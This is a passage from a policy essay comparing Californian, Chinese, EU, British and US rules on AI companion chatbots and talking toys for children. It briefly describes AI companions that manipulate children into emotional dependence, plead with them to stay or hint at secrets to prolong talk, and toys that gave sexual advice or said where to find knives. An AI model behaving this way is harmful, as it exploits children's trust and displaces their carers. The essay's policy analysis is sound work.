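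The toy ban is much blunter. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make, sell or offer for sale a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It names no starting date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws signed in 2026 do, and it expires four years later. Families may keep the toys they own. The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban therefore covers a stuffed dinosaur with a companion chatbot but not a robot sold as household help, even if the robot puts a child to bed every night. Bryson expected makers of robot nannies to sell them as toys to avoid liability, but California's ban gives them a reason not to.

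The other September law deals with emotional dependence directly. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027 and cover apps, robots and any talking toys that companies still run for families who already own them. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of these things with a child:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
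- claiming to understand her because of a special relationship
- encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that she needs to return often
- asking for purchases as though the relationship depended on them
- discouraging her from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult

By default, the chatbot must also keep no memory of past conversations for later use and send no notifications. It must limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child with a robot, a tutor and an app from three different companies could talk to them for a total of six hours a day.

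When a child threatens self-harm, California will require chatbot operators either to alert a parent or to connect the child to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the parental alert as mandatory. The law does not require a robot to fetch an adult when a child is merely upset, such as a three-year-old who is frightened of the dark.

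SB 1119 also deletes the 2025 law's duties towards known minors, and the deletion has no delayed effective date. California may therefore have neither the old duties nor SB 1119's new ones in force for the first half of 2027.

### China

Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describes the Chinese measures as the country's first regulations on AI companions. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't mention toys or robots, but they cover audio as well as text, so they probably apply to companion toys. 段, 王 and colleagues add that the industry ministry has published separate standards on the physical safety of humanoid robots and responsibility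 for them (*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 2026).

Companies must not offer minors a virtual relative or partner, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. They must not flatter users into emotional dependence or make it their goal to replace users' social lives. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. Of all these laws, this one comes closest to requiring a companion to simply say goodbye when the user does. It should cover a companion that hints at a secret to keep the user talking as well as one that pleads with the user to stay, while California's wording may not cover both.

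The same measures encourage companies to develop uses in childcare. They apparently allow a toy to do much of what a grandmother does, as long as it doesn't pretend to be one.

### Europe, Britain and Washington

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies to toys, robots and apps. But a regulator would have to show such harm or its likelihood, and no study of children's attachment to machines has shown either.

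The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* covers products meant for play by children under 14. According to EU Reporter, it applies from 1 August 2030. Makers will have to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, and the preamble says that for connected toys this should include risks to mental health where appropriate. However, the regulation leaves hazards that come from AI to the AI Act, whose stricter duties apply to toys that use AI as a safety component and need an outside assessment. A talking bear's voice isn't obviously a safety component, so both laws could fail to address a toy that made a child dependent without injuring her.

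The regulation also stops member states from banning compliant toys on health and safety grounds, so France, for example, would find it hard to copy California. The European Commission can act against a whole category of toys, but only in exceptional cases.

In Britain, the Cambridge researchers who studied Gabbo have recommended safety standards for AI toys. Britain's toy regulations date from 2011 and follow the European directive that the new regulation replaces, so they mostly cover physical, chemical and electrical hazards.

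The strictest of the American federal bills, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, announced a unanimous committee vote on 30 April. Civil liberties groups consider the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Two milder Senate bills followed. Senator John Curtis sponsored one, the SAFE KIDS Act, and named "unhealthy emotional dependence" among his reasons, as Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports. The other, described in News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic talk with children.

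The House passed its own online safety package in late June, but it differs from the Senate's versions (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). Several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

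| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Toddler's toy | Household robot | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Covered | Covered | Not addressed |
| California SB 867 | Signed; should start 1 January 2027 | Sale banned until 2031 | Only if meant for play | Addressed only by removing the toy |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties from 1 July 2027 | Covered | Covered | Addressed directly |
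| China's measures | In force | Probably covered | Probably covered | Addressed directly |
| EU AI Act ban | In force | Covered | Covered | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU toy regulation | Applies from August 2030 | Covered | Only if meant for play | Mental health is part of the maker's assessment |
| US GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee | Unclear | Unclear | Companions banned for minors |

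### A pause on sales

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's toy ban, argues that safety rules for this technology are at an early stage and need time to catch up. His evidence, set out in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026), is mainly the death of a 14-year-old who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and toys that gave sexual advice or said where to find knives. These are serious reasons for concern, but they aren't evidence of how a small child's attachment to a toy affects the child.

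Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, says young children may trust and follow conversational AI even when it is wrong, and fears they will form unhealthy attachments to it. The selective-trust experiments support only part of this, since five-year-olds usually stop believing a machine that makes obvious mistakes. So the ban is based on findings about what toys say and on precaution about children's attachment to them.

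Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban applies whatever safeguards a maker builds in. It will cover both a bear that says goodnight at seven and calls a parent when the child cries, and a bear that begs the child to stay. This gives makers little reason to develop the first kind for California. Some families will also lose help they value, particularly those with little other childcare. But the evidence that these toys benefit children is as thin as the evidence that they harm them, and four years without them is probably a small loss for most families. The loss would be larger if parents gave their toddlers phones with ordinary chatbots instead.

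A pause is most useful if someone uses it to gather evidence. The Californian text funds no studies, requires no review and makes no exception for toys built for research. It will expire in 2031 regardless of what has been learned by then. Researchers could still compare Californian children with children in neighbouring states, but they would learn much more if they assessed some of the children before shops stopped selling the toys.

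### Bans by age

An advantage of an age ban is that nobody has to prove that a particular child has become dependent. The GUARD Act sets the age limit at 18. So does a bill that New York's legislature passed in June, which carries fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She criticizes many of them for copying age checks and blanket bans from social media policy, where she thinks those measures failed. She prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Her argument is strongest for teenagers, some of whom may have good reasons to talk to an AI about something they can't tell their parents.

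An age check on an app usually fails to detect that the user is a toddler, because a parent sets up the account. California's new system has the same weakness because it relies mainly on age information from the app store or operating system, and the app that controls a household robot will often be on a mother's phone.

If the concern is attachment, the evidence supports banning sales for children under about three more strongly than banning them for everyone under 18. These children are still forming their first expectations of carers, and the Bucharest research suggests that some early losses are hard to reverse. They can't understand a disclosure, and they have little power to stop using a machine that an adult has put in the cot. Although this ban would also be precautionary, since nobody has shown that talking toys harm toddlers, there is also no evidence that toddlers need them. For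 six-year-olds, rules about how the toys behave seem more suitable than a ban.

### Rules about behaviour

Rules on particular features can follow the evidence more closely than a ban can. Of the limits graded earlier, the rule on goodbyes has the best support. The evidence for California's rule against claiming emotions comes from studies of older users. The state's default of no memory has less support, because a child isn't harmed just by feeling closer to a robot that remembers her. No study shows that a session becomes too long at one hour.

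Vague rules could make the machines worse. A company might worry that a robot that comforts a crying child is "encouraging reliance" on it for emotional support, and its safest legal choice would be a robot that changes the subject, as Gabbo did. A clearer rule would let a machine comfort a child, require it to call an adult when she is frightened or hurt, and forbid it from ever presenting itself as a better confidant than the people around her.

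Companies also have more to bargain over when a law regulates individual features. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. A four-year-old won't care whether the voice that soothes her comes from a companion, a tutor or a smart speaker, so exemptions should depend on what a product does with children rather than what its maker calls it.

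### Labels

Labels cost little and leave the choice to parents. But a notice that a toy has no feelings probably won't stop a child from loving it, as van Straten's experiments suggest, and a toddler may not understand the notice.

A label could be more useful to parents if it gave specific information. California's 2025 law only requires operators to say that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which doesn't help a parent choose between two AI toys. A parent might want to know which AI model a toy runs on, whether it ever asks a child to stay, and whom it calls in an emergency. The EU will require every toy to have a digital passport that buyers can open with a QR code, which would be an obvious place for this information.

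### Who has to prove safety

California, China and the EU all require some assessment before a product goes on sale, but companies mostly do it themselves, and none of these laws requires a trial with children. Critics of AI toys want makers to prove that the toys are safe. The makers have the money, the product and the records of conversations, while a parent can't tell whether her daughter would have been more secure without the toy. A child's first years can't be repeated if the product turns out to be harmful.

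The opposing argument is that nobody required such proof for teddy bears, picture books or nurseries, and that no trial can prove a product harmless. A trial can only rule out harm above a certain size. Suppose 60% of children are securely attached to their parents and a talking toy makes no difference. The table shows roughly how many children a trial with two equal groups would need to have an 80% chance of ruling out a given fall in that share at the usual statistical standard.

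| Fall in the share of secure children to rule out | Children needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 750 |
| 5 percentage points | 3,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 19,000 |

Very few toy companies could run even the smallest of these trials. Yet if a million children had the toy, a fall of two percentage points in the share who are securely attached would mean 20,000 fewer securely attached children. Requiring full proof from every company would leave the market to the largest firms, which would make concentration worse.

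A burden that grows with a product's reach would be more reasonable. Before selling any talking toy, a maker could pay an independent laboratory to check how the toy handles goodbyes, distress and questions about its feelings, which would take days. Once a product had, say, 100,000 young users, its maker could help pay for an independent trial. If a large trial found no harm, regulators should relax the rules, which would shift some of the burden to critics.

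Under California's new law, SB 1119, a child who sues for emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. A girl who gradually came to take her troubles to an AI instead of her father might not be distressed at all. Public prosecutors don't face that requirement, so they would probably have to bring any case about this kind of displacement.

### One model and very many children

None of these laws is meant to limit how many children one company's model may help to raise. China comes closest to counting them, by requiring a safety assessment when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages and the time they spend on the service, but a service that passes can keep growing.

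China's measures also require training data to conform to "core socialist values" and forbid output that goes against them. The measures restrain companies that want to exploit a child's affection, but they push every AI carer in the country towards the same values. This should alarm anyone who fears a state shaping children through AI, even if the rules on dependence are better than most.

In California, an operator with less than $500 million in yearly revenue needs no independent audit before 2032. Because the threshold is based on revenue rather than the number of children reached, a small toymaker with a million customers would be exempt. Ten small toymakers that rented the same model would count as ten separate operators. SB 1119 does require a new risk assessment before any update that materially changes a chatbot, which makes it somewhat harder for an owner to change a carer overnight.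 However, the assessment covers serious harm to an individual child, so it would miss a slight lean towards trusting authority, even though the earlier calculation suggests that such a lean could shift a generation's attitudes.

Competition between similar models would not prevent this. Regulators could therefore start by requiring companies to report how many children use each underlying model and for how long, and to publish what they train each model to encourage. Companies could also keep old versions so that outsiders could compare a model's answers to the same questions before and after an update. No model is yet known to act as a carer for very many children, so capping the number of children per model would be premature, but it will be much easier to start counting them now than after a generation has grown up with one.
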